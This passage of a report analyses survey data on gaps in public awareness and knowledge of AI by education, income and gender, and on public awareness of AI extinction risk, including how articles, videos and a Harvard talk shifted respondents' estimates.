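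The unchanged gap can also be described as a delay of about two and a half years. In June 2025, people with a high-school diploma or less reached 38 percent, roughly where postgraduates had been in December 2022. AI has stayed in the news longer than Tichenor and colleagues expected of most subjects, and awareness among less educated people has kept rising. But a government can propose, debate and pass an AI law in two and a half years, so the delay may matter more than it would for a technology that changes slowly.

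The trend looks much more encouraging when measured by the share of adults who had heard nothing at all about AI. In 2022, that share was 25 percent among lower-income adults and 4 percent among upper-income adults. By 2026, it was 6 percent and 1 percent, so the gap had shrunk from 21 points to 5. Most of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since upper-income adults had almost no room left to improve.

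### The wider gap on chatbots

Americans' awareness of chatbots differed more by income than their awareness of AI in general. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59 percent of upper-income adults had heard a lot about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, compared with 36 percent of lower-income adults, a gap of 23 points and an odds ratio of about 2.6. Four percent of upper-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 20 percent of lower-income adults.

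Those last two figures resemble the ones for AI in general three years earlier, when 4 and 25 percent had heard nothing about it. As a general term becomes familiar to everyone, the inequality in awareness may shift to newer and more specific terms. A pollster who kept asking only about "AI" would then see the gap in basic awareness disappear, even though it remained for the newer terms. If that happened with chatbots, it could happen again with AI agents or with proposals to regulate them.

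Part of the income gap in awareness of chatbots probably comes from age. Thirty percent of adults aged 65 or older had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 5 percent of those under 30, and retired people often have low incomes. The published percentages do not separate the effects of age and income. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that the share of all adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 percent in August 2024 to 44 percent in February 2026, but these figures do not break down the 2024 answers by income, so they cannot show whether the income gap is growing.

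*Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys, a year apart, of a representative panel of 12,224 Americans. People with a college education or a higher income were more likely to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These differences in use were not shrinking, and many seemed to be widening. In Pew's 2026 survey, 66 percent of upper-income adults and 41 percent of lower-income adults used chatbots.

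These surveys all rely on self-reports. *The Emerging AI Divide in the United States* (Daepp and Counts, 2024) instead compares how often people in different American states and counties searched for ChatGPT online. Education was the strongest positive predictor of search rates, even after controlling for other social differences and local industries. However, the data describe places rather than individuals, and counties with many graduates often have a university, whose students may have done the searching. Still, the gap in searches makes it unlikely that educated people merely claim to have heard more about AI.

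### A quiz on everyday AI

In December 2022, Pew also tested what people knew about AI with six multiple-choice questions. Each asked which of four features in an ordinary setting, such as email or online shopping, used AI, and included a "not sure" option. The email question was the hardest, with 51 percent answering correctly. The right answer was sorting messages as spam, and one of the wrong answers was marking a message as read. On the easiest question, about fitness trackers that analyze exercise and sleep, 68 percent answered correctly. The average score was 3.7 out of 6, and 30 percent of adults got all six right.

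| Group, December 2022 | Heard "a lot" about AI | All six correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 37% | 53% | 4.7 |
| College degree | 30% | 46% | 4.6 |
| Some college | 28% | 28% | 3.8 |
| High school or less | 19% | 14% | 2.7 |
| Upper income | 37% | 52% | 4.7 |
| Middle income | 27% | 33% | 3.9 |
| Lower income | 20% | 15% | 2.8 |

The gaps in tested knowledge were about twice as wide as the gaps in reported awareness among the same respondents. Between the most and least educated, the gap was 39 points for full marks (odds ratio 6.9) and 18 points for having heard a lot about AI (odds ratio 2.5). The difficulty of getting full marks does not explain the wider gap, since 86 percent of the most educated and 49 percent of the least educated got at least three answers right, a gap of 37 points.

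Graduates seem slower than others to describe what they have heard about AI as "a lot." Among people with a college degree, 46 percent got every quiz question right, but only 30 percent said they had heard a lot. Among people with a high-school diploma or less, more said they had heard a lot (19 percent) than got every question right (14 percent). Reported awareness and knowledge generally rise together. People who said they had heard a lot averaged 4.7 correct answers, and those who said they had heard nothing averaged 1.4. But 13 percent of those who said they had heard a lot got no more than two questions right. The stable gap in Pew's awareness series could therefore hide a larger gap in knowledge, and because the quiz was given only once, its results cannot show whether the knowledge gap is growing.

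The quiz's flaws do not all bias the results in the same direction. It was too easy for the best informed. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks found that its six questions were best at distinguishing between people slightly below average, and distinguished poorly between people who knew a great deal. More than half of postgraduates had the top score, and a harder test might have put them further ahead.

However, several questions were about products people have to buy, such as fitness trackers and security cameras that send an alert when a stranger is at the door. In 2026, 47 percent of upper-income adults had a smartwatch, compared with 31 percent of lower-income adults, and 28 percent had a doorbell that uses AI, compared with 12 percent. People probably recognize AI more easily in devices they own, so some of the income gap may reflect differences in ownership more than in understanding.

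Willingness to guess also affects the scores, because Pew counted "not sure" as a wrong answer. Between 20 and 27 percent of adults chose it on each question. Women chose it more often than men, which is a known pattern in quizzes on science and politics. If people with less schooling are also more reluctant to guess, their scores somewhat understate what they know.

### Hearing about AI and using it

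*Rich more likely to use AI study finds* (2026), a Taylor & Francis press release, describes a later analysis of Pew's data by Sai Wang and colleagues at Hong Kong Baptist University. They used answers from 10,087 adults to measure awareness (recognizing where AI is in use), familiarity (how much people thought they knew about AI), and how often people used AI. People with more education or income scored higher on all three, and education was more closely related to use than income was.

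To the researchers' surprise, how informed people felt about AI predicted their ability to spot it better than how often they used it. Wang attributes this to much AI being hidden inside other products. Someone can listen to recommended songs every day without learning that software chose them. Unequal access to computers and the internet, an older kind of digital inequality, was at least visible to the people who lacked access.

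The measure of use is a weakness of this comparison. Pew asked people how often they thought they interacted with AI, which leaves out interactions they did not recognize. Among people who did well on the quiz, 44 percent thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12 percent of those who did badly. The true difference in use was probably smaller. This flaw should have made use look like a better predictor of awareness than it is, but familiarity still predicted awareness better. The analysis cannot establish cause. Feeling informed may lead people to notice AI, or they may feel informed because they often notice it.

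Wang and colleagues conclude that handing out AI tools may not close the gap. They recommend campaigns and local workshops that explain AI in plain language with practical examples. This is a reasonable inference for the kind of knowledge in the quiz, although they did not test any workshops. The case against relying on use is probably stronger for knowledge of AI risk. People can discover that a chatbot makes mistakes by using it, but they would not learn from everyday use the argument that people might lose control of a more capable system.

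### A harder test with a smaller gap

A Rutgers University survey found much smaller differences. Megan Schumann of the university's communications office reported in February 2025 that researchers had shown nearly 4,800 Americans eight statements about AI the previous fall, three of them true. Respondents could answer "accurate," "inaccurate" or "not sure" to each. The researchers classed the 23 percent who gave at least five correct answers as highly knowledgeable.

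Twenty-nine percent of people with graduate degrees reached that level, compared with 20 percent of people without a college degree. So did 27 percent of people earning more than $100,000, compared with 19 percent of those earning less than $25,000. The odds ratio is about 1.6 for both comparisons. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said the divide did not yet "seem insurmountable."

These figures don't show that the knowledge gap closed between 2022 and 2024, partly because they compare different groups. The Rutgers comparison puts people with some college education in the lower group, whereas the widest gap in Pew's quiz is with people who never went to college. Comparing Pew's postgraduates with people who have some college education reduces the gap in full marks from 39 to 25 points, which is still far more than 9.

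The form of the test probably explains more. Each statement had only two substantive answers, so a person who tossed a coin for every statement would have a 36 percent chance of getting at least five right (93 of the 256 possible combinations of right and wrong answers). Only 23 percent of real respondents did that well, presumably because many of them chose "not sure" rather than guessing. A score that depends so much on luck and willingness to guess will blur the difference between any two groups. In Pew's quiz, by contrast, someone guessing among the four features would get all six right about once in 4,000 attempts.

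Pew's larger gap is therefore better evidence about everyday uses of AI, which is what Pew asked about. The Rutgers result is a warning that the size of an education gap depends on the test. A single quiz, whether it finds a large gap or a small one, is weak evidence of how much people differ in their knowledge of AI as a whole.

### Social media and thinking it through

Neither survey covers where people learned about AI. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Knowledge Gap in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 965 American adults and found that those who came across more information about AI on social media knew more about it. More educated people also knew more.

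The researchers then checked whether exposure *moderated* the gap, meaning whether the difference in knowledge between people of higher and lower socioeconomic status was larger or smaller among people who saw a lot of AI content. They found no such effect. To see why this leaves the gap in place, suppose graduates would answer six questions correctly and other people four, and that heavy exposure is worth one more correct answer to everybody. The scores become seven and five. Everyone has learned something and the gap is still two. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

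This result resembles the 41-issue study's finding for television more than its finding for newspapers, whose coverage widened the gap. But the survey included only 965 people, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

*Information elaboration*, the habit of thinking new information through and connecting it with what one already knows, made a difference. Li and colleagues found that exposure to AI content went with a smaller gap among people who did a lot of this than among people who did little. The gap did not necessarily vanish, and a survey at one point in time cannot show that elaboration was the cause, because a less educated person who reflects on posts about AI may also have a job that involves it or a son who works in the industry.

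If the relation is causal, more posts and videos will probably raise knowledge without making it more equal. Giving people a reason to stop and think about what they have seen, for instance by tying it to their work, would help more. In the German search experiment, having a reason to look for information did not help less educated people catch up, but they had to find the information themselves.

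### Other countries

The American pattern is common elsewhere. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries the same question about how much they had heard of AI, and the median share across countries who had heard a lot was 34 percent. Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025) reports that more educated people were more likely to say they had heard a lot in most of these countries. In some of them, less educated people were also less likely to answer the question, which makes the size of the gap uncertain.

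Awareness varied more between countries than between rich and poor Americans. In Kenya, 12 percent had heard a lot about AI, compared with 47 percent in the United States and 53 percent in Japan. The 35-point gap between the United States and Kenya is about twice the American income gap. National wealth does not explain all of the variation, since the figure was 52 percent in France and only 30 percent in Spain.

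In Europe, researchers have asked similar questions about algorithms, the rules that programs follow to do things like choose which news a person sees. Eder and Sjøvaag review several of these studies in *Artificial intelligence and the dawn of an algorithmic divide* (2024). In Norway, the most educated people reported the highest awareness of algorithms. A survey of 10,960 people across Europe found that 48 percent had little or no idea what an algorithm was, and that people with more formal education were more familiar with the term. Another study of 28 countries found that, on average, more educated people were more aware of AI.

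The most informative of the studies reviewed is from the Netherlands, because it tested for false beliefs as well as ignorance. One misconception was that algorithms can solve every problem in society. Less educated people held more misconceptions, as did older people. For a government that needs informed citizens, such false beliefs may be worse than ignorance, because someone who thinks AI can solve everything has less reason to look it up before voting on it than someone who knows nothing about it.

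These studies make it unlikely that the education gap is a peculiarity of American schools or media. They don't show whether the gap is growing, because each describes a single period, and several predate ChatGPT.

### Awareness of rules and risks

Hardly any surveys ask whether people have heard of the rules that govern AI. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) is an exception. It reports that 65.6 percent of respondents had heard of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, but only 29.8 percent had heard of the AI Act. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI Act was still a proposal, while the GDPR had been in force for five years and had led to consent notices on nearly every website in Europe. Still, most respondents had not heard of the Union's main AI law at the stage when legislators could most easily have changed it.

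Having heard of a law is a low standard, and Pew's questions did not test knowledge of AI risk at all. In 2025, 57 percent of the people Pew surveyed rated the risks of AI to society as high, but that opinion does not show whether they had heard the arguments. Someone who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI might have heard about share prices, homework or talking toys. Pew's six-question quiz asked about uses of AI such as spam filters and playlists, so a person's score does not show whether they knew the argument that companies may be unable to control more capable systems.

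In 2026, Pew also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, while 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 4 percent gave a negative opinion of AI. These results don't show that few people think about the dangers of AI, because the question asked for a type of technology, and someone who is very worried about AI might still answer "ChatGPT."

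These data therefore don't establish that graduates also know more about AI risk, but it is plausible because more educated people often know more about other public matters. Pollsters could test this by asking people whether the law where they live requires companies to test powerful AI systems for safety before release, or who has to pay when an AI system causes damage. Voters who get such questions wrong may not realize that there are changes they could ask their legislators to make.

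## Why women report hearing less about AI and worry more

In February 2026, 55 percent of American men and 41 percent of women told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. That 14-point gap is nearly as wide as the one between upper-income and lower-income adults. Lower-income adults also use chatbots much less than upper-income adults do, but women use them about as much as men. In the same survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women used chatbots at least occasionally.

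Women were also more worried. Sixty-eight percent of women thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 58 percent of men. When Pew asked how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, 33 percent of women expected a negative effect and 17 percent a positive one. Among men, 27 percent expected a negative effect and 29 percent a positive one. Both groups were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, which 43 percent of women and 36 percent of men expected to be negative.

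Women may know less about AI than men do, or they may say they know less than men who know the same amount. They may also judge the same facts differently. Some evidence supports all three, but lack of awareness explains very little of the worry.

### The gap since 2022

| Pew survey answer | Men | Women | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard a lot about AI, 2022 | 37% | 17% | 20 | 2.9 |
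| Heard a lot about AI, 2026 | 55% | 41% | 14 | 1.8 |
| Heard a lot about chatbots, 2026 | 48% | 38% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Ever use a chatbot, 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 | 1.1 |
| Use a chatbot daily, 2026 | 27% | 20% | 7 | 1.5 |

In 2022, the awareness gap between men and women was wider than the gap between income groups. By 2026 the gender gap had narrowed by both measures, while the income gap had hardly changed. The six-point change has a margin of error of about four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although Pew's new wording may have contributed. It is not a ceiling effect either, since 45 percent of men had still not heard a lot.

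The gap in chatbot use closed faster. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that similar shares of men and women now use chatbots, whereas in 2024 men led by 11 points. Part of that change may come from who was asked, because in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Men still use chatbots more often, and 22 percent of men feel extremely or very confident using them, compared with 15 percent of women.

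### Guessing on the quiz

Men did better than women on Pew's 2022 quiz about everyday uses of AI. Thirty-eight percent of men and 23 percent of women got all six questions right, and men averaged 4.0 correct answers to women's 3.3. But "not sure" counted as a wrong answer, and women chose it more often.

Suppose a man and a woman each know three of the six answers. She chooses "not sure" for the other three and scores 3. He guesses among the four options on each of them, gets one in four right on average, and can expect to score 3.75. That difference is about as large as the real gap between men's and women's scores, though neither person knows more.

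But blind guessing probably can't explain the whole gap. Adults chose "not sure" an average of about 1.3 times over the six questions. If all those answers had come from women, they would have averaged about 2.6 each, and guessing instead would have raised their average score by about 0.65, almost the whole gap of 0.7. Men chose "not sure" too, so the true effect must be smaller. Guessing on a hunch could raise scores further. A woman who suspects that spam filters use AI but isn't certain gets the same score for "not sure" as someone who has no idea.

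Comparing the gender gap with the education gap also suggests that women claim less awareness relative to their knowledge than men do. Between the most and least educated, the gap in perfect quiz scores was about twice as wide as the gap in reported awareness. Between men and women, the quiz gap was 15 points, narrower than the 20-point gap in reported awareness. More women got every question right (23 percent) than said they had heard a lot about AI (17 percent), while for men the two figures were nearly equal. This suggests that reported awareness understates the knowledge gap between education groups and overstates the one between men and women.

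### Two executives who do not exist

*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), a report from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, combines a survey of more than 5,000 American adults with records of online browsing and an analysis of news articles. To test whether respondents overstated their knowledge, the researchers asked if they knew who various AI executives were and included two made-up names.

*The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 98 percent of men claimed to know who Elon Musk was, and 73 percent claimed to know who Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was. Fifty-three percent of men and 40 percent of women also claimed to know Susan Milner and Craig Dalton, who do not exist.

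That is a 13-point gap where there was nothing to know, almost the same as Pew's 14-point gap in having heard a lot about AI. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that Pew's gap is entirely overclaiming, but it shows that a gap of that size can arise without any difference in knowledge. Some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes, because the names sound ordinary. A man who has read about dozens of AI executives might easily think he remembers another one, which would make part of the overclaiming a side effect of following the news.

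Men and women differed much less on factual questions than in confidence or name recognition, according to IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026). Yildirim (2026), in *Men Are Shaping the Future of AI*, adds that they gave wrong answers at about the same rate, but women were more likely to admit that they did not know. If so, men must have given more right answers, and some of the knowledge gap is probably real. Work may be one reason, since employed women reported less access than men to AI training, mentorship and encouragement to use AI.

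Self-reports of use raise a similar problem. In the Harvard survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but the desktop browsing records showed no statistically significant difference. Women may forget or discount occasional use, or men may exaggerate theirs. The records also leave out phones, and the sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference. Among people who used AI, the records showed that men spent 4.6 percent of their browsing time on it and women 2.9 percent, which agrees with Pew's finding that men use chatbots more often.

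### Does hearing more reduce worry?

In Pew's 2026 survey, 31 percent of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to have a negative effect on them personally, the same share as among people who had heard only a little. This is evidence against the idea that women worry more because they have heard less, since in that case the people who had heard less should be more pessimistic. People who had heard a lot were more likely to expect a positive effect (29 percent against 17) and less likely to be unsure (12 percent against 24).

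Women are 14 points less likely than men to have heard a lot about AI. If awareness is related to opinion in the same way for both sexes, this gap would account for roughly 2 of the 12 points by which men lead in expecting a positive effect, and none of the 6 points by which women lead in expecting a negative one.

Whether people say they have heard "a lot" about AI is a crude measure of awareness, and a test of knowledge might explain more. In 2022, Kennedy and colleagues found that 42 percent of people with low quiz scores were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31 percent of those with full marks. But even among those with full marks, only 21 percent were more excited than concerned.

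The remaining explanations are differences in judgment or in what people stand to lose. Yildirim points out that sexual deepfakes, fake images made without the subject's consent, most often show women and children, and that AI may hit office and customer service jobs held mostly by women. A payroll clerk and a roofer could read the same article and reasonably expect AI to affect them differently. But unequal danger may not fully explain the gap either, since a British study of online harms found that women were more fearful than men despite similar exposure.

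### Worry and use in Britain

Stephany and Duszynski (2026) argue in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* that women's concern about society helps explain why they use AI less. They analyzed two waves of a British government survey, with 4,225 respondents in 2023 and 4,947 in 2024. About 21 percent of men and 15.5 percent of women used generative AI, which produces text or images, for personal purposes at least weekly.

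The gap of about 5 points widened to 9 among people who saw AI as a risk to the environment and to 17 among those who saw it as a risk to mental health. It was just under 5 among people who were optimistic about AI, but reached 46 among people who both worried about mental health and rated their understanding of AI highly.

That last figure calls for caution because the researchers compared many combinations of characteristics and showed results for groups as small as 50 people. In a group of 50, split evenly between men and women, the margin of error for the gap would be up to 28 points, and the largest of many noisy results is usually an exaggeration. Among people worried about both mental health and jobs, the gap was only 6 points, which does not fit well with the idea that the gap widens with worry.

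The researchers also tried to predict who used AI frequently. They gave each person a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the share of four risks that person saw in AI: to mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs. They used *random forests*, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees, with separate models for men and women in three age groups. The risk score contributed more to the predictions for women than for men in every age group. Among people aged 18 to 35, it was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. None of the models predicted use very well. They scored between 0.61 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

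Stephany and Duszynski matched people from 2023 with others of the same sex and similar age, education and occupation in 2024. In pairs under 36 where the 2024 respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, AI use rose from 14 to 34 percent among women and from 22 to 38 percent among men. Only the women's increase was statistically significant, but the two increases were similar in size, at 20 and 16 points. Men and women differed more in pairs where the 2024 respondent reported a better understanding of AI. Women's use was 13 points higher in 2024 and men's was 27 points higher, so training might widen the gap in use. The study compared different people in each year, and using AI may make people optimistic rather than the other way around.

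The study's main argument is that women's caution may be a reasonable response to harms that nobody has yet fixed, so men's lower concern should not be the standard. That is a fair objection to treating worry as a lack of confidence. But the data only link concern with use and can't show whether the concern is justified. The four risks also don't include loss of control, so the study provides little evidence about how men and women judge extinction risk.

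Later American figures also fit poorly with the theory that worry keeps women from using AI. The gap in chatbot use between men and women closed in the United States, but women remained more worried than men. Worry may now affect how often women use chatbots more than whether they try them. Some women may also have started because an employer expected it, whatever they thought of AI.

### Who speaks about AI

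News about AI names and cites men far more often than women. In the Shorenstein Center's analysis of more than 78,000 American articles, men's names appeared in headlines 14.6 times as often as women's, and journalists cited men as experts 4.3 times as often. A few famous executives, such as Musk and Altman, probably account for much of the imbalance in headlines. They are a less convincing explanation for the imbalance among experts, because reporters can choose whom to call. According to Yildirim, men's share of the quotations was out of proportion to their share of people working in AI.

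Tichenor and colleagues blamed part of the education gap on editors who tailored the news to educated readers. News in which men explain what other men are doing might similarly be less likely to hold women's attention. The Harvard researchers did not test whether women would follow AI more closely if more of the experts were women.

Women also hold a smaller share of the leadership and technical jobs in which people decide how to build AI. Survey respondents of both sexes thought AI development represented men's needs and perspectives better than women's. Voting and answering polls are among the few ways most women can influence AI, so it matters whether officials take their answers seriously.

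### Discounting the less aware

Women say they have heard less about AI than men have, but they do not appear indifferent to it. Nearly half use chatbots, and two-thirds think AI is moving too fast. Lower-income Americans fit the more usual pattern of a knowledge gap, in which the group that knows less is also less engaged. Among them, 27 percent are unsure how AI will affect them, compared with 11 percent of upper-income adults.

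People who have heard little about AI may be poor judges of how to regulate it when a policy depends on technical facts, such as whether a safety test can detect a particular danger. But reported awareness is a bad way to find out who knows those facts, because it partly measures confidence. If a government listened only to people who said they had heard a lot about AI, about 57 of every 100 would be men, assuming equal numbers of men and women to begin with. Some would be included because they were more willing to claim knowledge.

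This would change little on the speed of AI, since most men also think it is advancing too quickly. It could change which side appeared to have a majority on a question that divided the public more evenly. It would also exclude people who know a good deal about what matters to them, such as how their employer uses AI, but who wouldn't say they had heard a lot about AI.

None of this means women's views are more accurate than men's. To measure how well informed a group is, pollsters can ask factual questions and report "not sure" separately from wrong answers. They can also add a few invented names, as the Harvard researchers did, to estimate how much people overstate what they know.

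## Articles, videos and talks about extinction risk: who learns from them

Few pollsters have asked about extinction risk in the same words for long enough to show a trend. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more public awareness of threats to human survival, is one that has. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. The question doesn't mention AI, so it measures unprompted awareness. Answers such as "robots" or "computers" count as naming AI, but "technology" alone does not.

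The share naming AI has risen almost fivefold, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, posted no later than August 30, 2026.

| Survey | Share naming AI | Margin of error (300 people) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 points |
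| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 points |

For a share *p* of *n* people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The latest figure, 34 percent of 300 people, has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/300), or 5.4 points. The margin for a change between two surveys combines both errors, which gives √(4.8² + 5.4²) = 7.2 points for the change since December 2025. The share rose by 10 points in that time, which is unlikely to be chance, though the rise from 12 to 15 percent between 2023 and 2024 could easily be chance.

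Awareness has almost certainly grown. The Observatory also thinks, more tentatively, that the rise is speeding up, but this is unproven. The share grew by 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025 (0.45 points a month) and by 10 points in roughly the next eight (1.25 points a month). The difference between those rates is 0.8 points a month, which is within the margin of error of about 1.1 points for samples this small.

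The formula assumes a random sample, but the participants come from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys for pay. One commenter on an earlier Observatory study warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory calls its method rough because some participants do not take the questions seriously, and it does not consider the 34 percent figure very meaningful in isolation.

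### Who names AI

A British survey gives some idea of how much the sample matters. In summer 2024, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults nearly the same question, also through Prolific, and weighted the answers to match the population on education, age, vote and other characteristics. Nine percent named AI, 58 percent climate change, and 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

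Education made little or no difference to whether people in Britain named AI, so a sample with too many graduates would not have distorted the British figure much. A sample with too few conservatives might have distorted it, because voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that this may be an artifact, because Reform voters named climate change less often, which left room for another answer.

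Men may have named AI slightly more often than women, but the difference could be due to chance. Unprompted awareness of AI as an extinction risk seemed about equally rare in every group, but gaps can only be small when hardly anyone knows about something, as with the tobacco lawsuits in the 41-issue study. If half the respondents were graduates, the survey could also have missed a difference of nearly three points, such as 10.4 percent of graduates and 7.6 percent of everyone else. Awareness in the United States is now high enough for a sizable gap, but the Observatory's posts give only totals.

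Limiting respondents to three answers creates another difficulty. Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* pointed out that someone may know the argument about AI and still think three other events more probable. The Observatory replied that this would seldom matter, because few people have three other serious extinction concerns. But about 90 percent of British respondents listed exactly three causes, and most of them left out AI, which suggests that the limit could matter a good deal. The method also counts people as unaware if they leave out AI because they have studied the argument and find it weak.

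### Why prompted concern is higher

Far more people express concern when a pollster brings up the danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned, and 38 percent very concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." That is more than twice the share who named AI in the Observatory's latest survey.

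The same difference existed three years earlier. In April 2023, 12 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI. That month the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned.

Recognizing a danger is easier than recalling it, and the two questions also set different standards. People would name AI in the Observatory's survey only if they ranked it among the three most probable causes of extinction. They can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival if they just think that the chance is above zero and the outcome would be terrible. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent could, without contradicting themselves, choose climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic in one survey and "very concerned" in the other.

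Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cautions that answers can shift substantially with the wording and the options. For example, in the 2026 survey behind YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, fewer than had worried about AI doing so in 2023. This is illogical, because AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. "AI" probably brings to mind a threat that "technology" does not.

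In Britain, a list of possible causes had a similar effect. YouGov (2023) let people choose the top threats to human survival from a list, and 17 percent chose AI, up from 7 percent in February 2022. Rethink Priorities later got 9 percent without a list, even though its respondents gave more answers each. It suggests that people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it, or that they may have thought of it but feared looking silly. In the second case, an open question would understate awareness, and some of the recent American rise could come from people who now feel free to mention what they already believed.

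The concern people express when prompted is also a poor guide to their priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Because 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, only about 2 percent thought it likely and named AI. That is roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6 percent among all voters.

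People who expected the end of humanity would presumably rank it above the price of groceries, unless they thought it was very distant or nobody could prevent it. Many of the 27 percent probably gave a quick answer to a question they had not considered before. The high figures from prompted questions are good evidence that few Americans dismiss the danger out of hand, but people can be concerned without having heard why anyone thinks control of AI might fail.

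### One article or one video

The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* summarizes a 2023 study in which Alexia Georgiadis tested whether a single article or video changes such answers. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered questions about extinction, read or watched one item, then answered the questions again. The items included a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a 500-word explanation from the news site Vox.

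Afterward, an average of 40 percent of participants (26 to 64 percent, depending on the item) named AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

The first of those averages is weak evidence of a settled belief. Participants put the chance at 13.5 percent before seeing anything, although only about 7 percent of the Americans had named AI as a possible cause. The Observatory has since explained that many people give a number when asked for one, sometimes a high one, even if they see no such risk. If the starting figures are partly guesses, the rise of 6.8 points may mean only that people guessed again with the word "extinction" fresh in their minds.

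Effects were larger for video than for articles (by 4.8 percent), for women than for men (4.3 percent), and for people with a bachelor's degree than for those with other levels of education (3.0 percent). Georgiadis reports these differences in percent but probably means percentage points on the estimated chance of extinction. If half the participants were women, a 4.3-point difference would mean that women's estimates rose by about 9 points and men's by less than 5.

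Women are less likely than men to say they have heard a lot about AI, so articles, videos and talks that affect women more could narrow the gap in awareness. But women already worry more about AI, so the same items would widen the gap in concern.

The education result only partly fits the knowledge gap hypothesis. If the same article moves a graduate further than a warehouse worker who left school at 18, publicity will widen the gap between them even when both read it. But "other levels" includes people with master's degrees and doctorates, who responded less than people with a bachelor's degree, and the hypothesis predicts that they should respond at least as much. The difference is also the smallest of the three and the least certain statistically. Television widened the gap less than newspapers did in the 41-issue study, but the larger effect of video does not show that video is more equal,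 because Georgiadis's summary compares only the average effects of the two formats.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Participants who read an article about AI wiping out humanity and then see the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers want. A second group that read about something else and answered twice would have shown how much of the 6.8 points came from the article. Comparisons between demographic groups are also less reliable, because if women or graduates are more inclined to give the answer that seems to be wanted, they would appear to have learned more.

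Georgiadis did not question anyone again later. She cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last, which would leave 3.4 points.

### Trusted outlets and longer articles

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item. Of the participants who read an article in *The Economist*, 52 percent then named AI for the first time or ranked it higher. The figure was 48 percent each for items from CNN and CNBC and for an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of shutting down advanced AI development. It was about 30 percent for an article and a video from Fox News. Longer articles tended to work better than short ones.

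The researchers thought trust might explain the ranking. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55 and 62 percent in the two Fox groups. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, so it may have contained less of the argument. With 50 people in each group, the 22-point difference between *The Economist* and Fox has a margin of error of about 19 points. The Fox video raised the estimated chance of extinction, the other main measure, by 8 points, about as much as *The Economist* did, while another *Time* article raised it by only 4.

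If trust and length do matter, they probably make awareness more unequal. The participants in these experiments read what the researchers gave them, so the results show how people respond to the material but not whether they would choose to read it. Outside an experiment, few people without a degree are likely to finish a long article in *The Economist*, and people who distrust the established press will not start one.

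### An evening at Harvard

Audience selection is most extreme at a public lecture. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align with human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

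*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. How much their estimates changed depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments.

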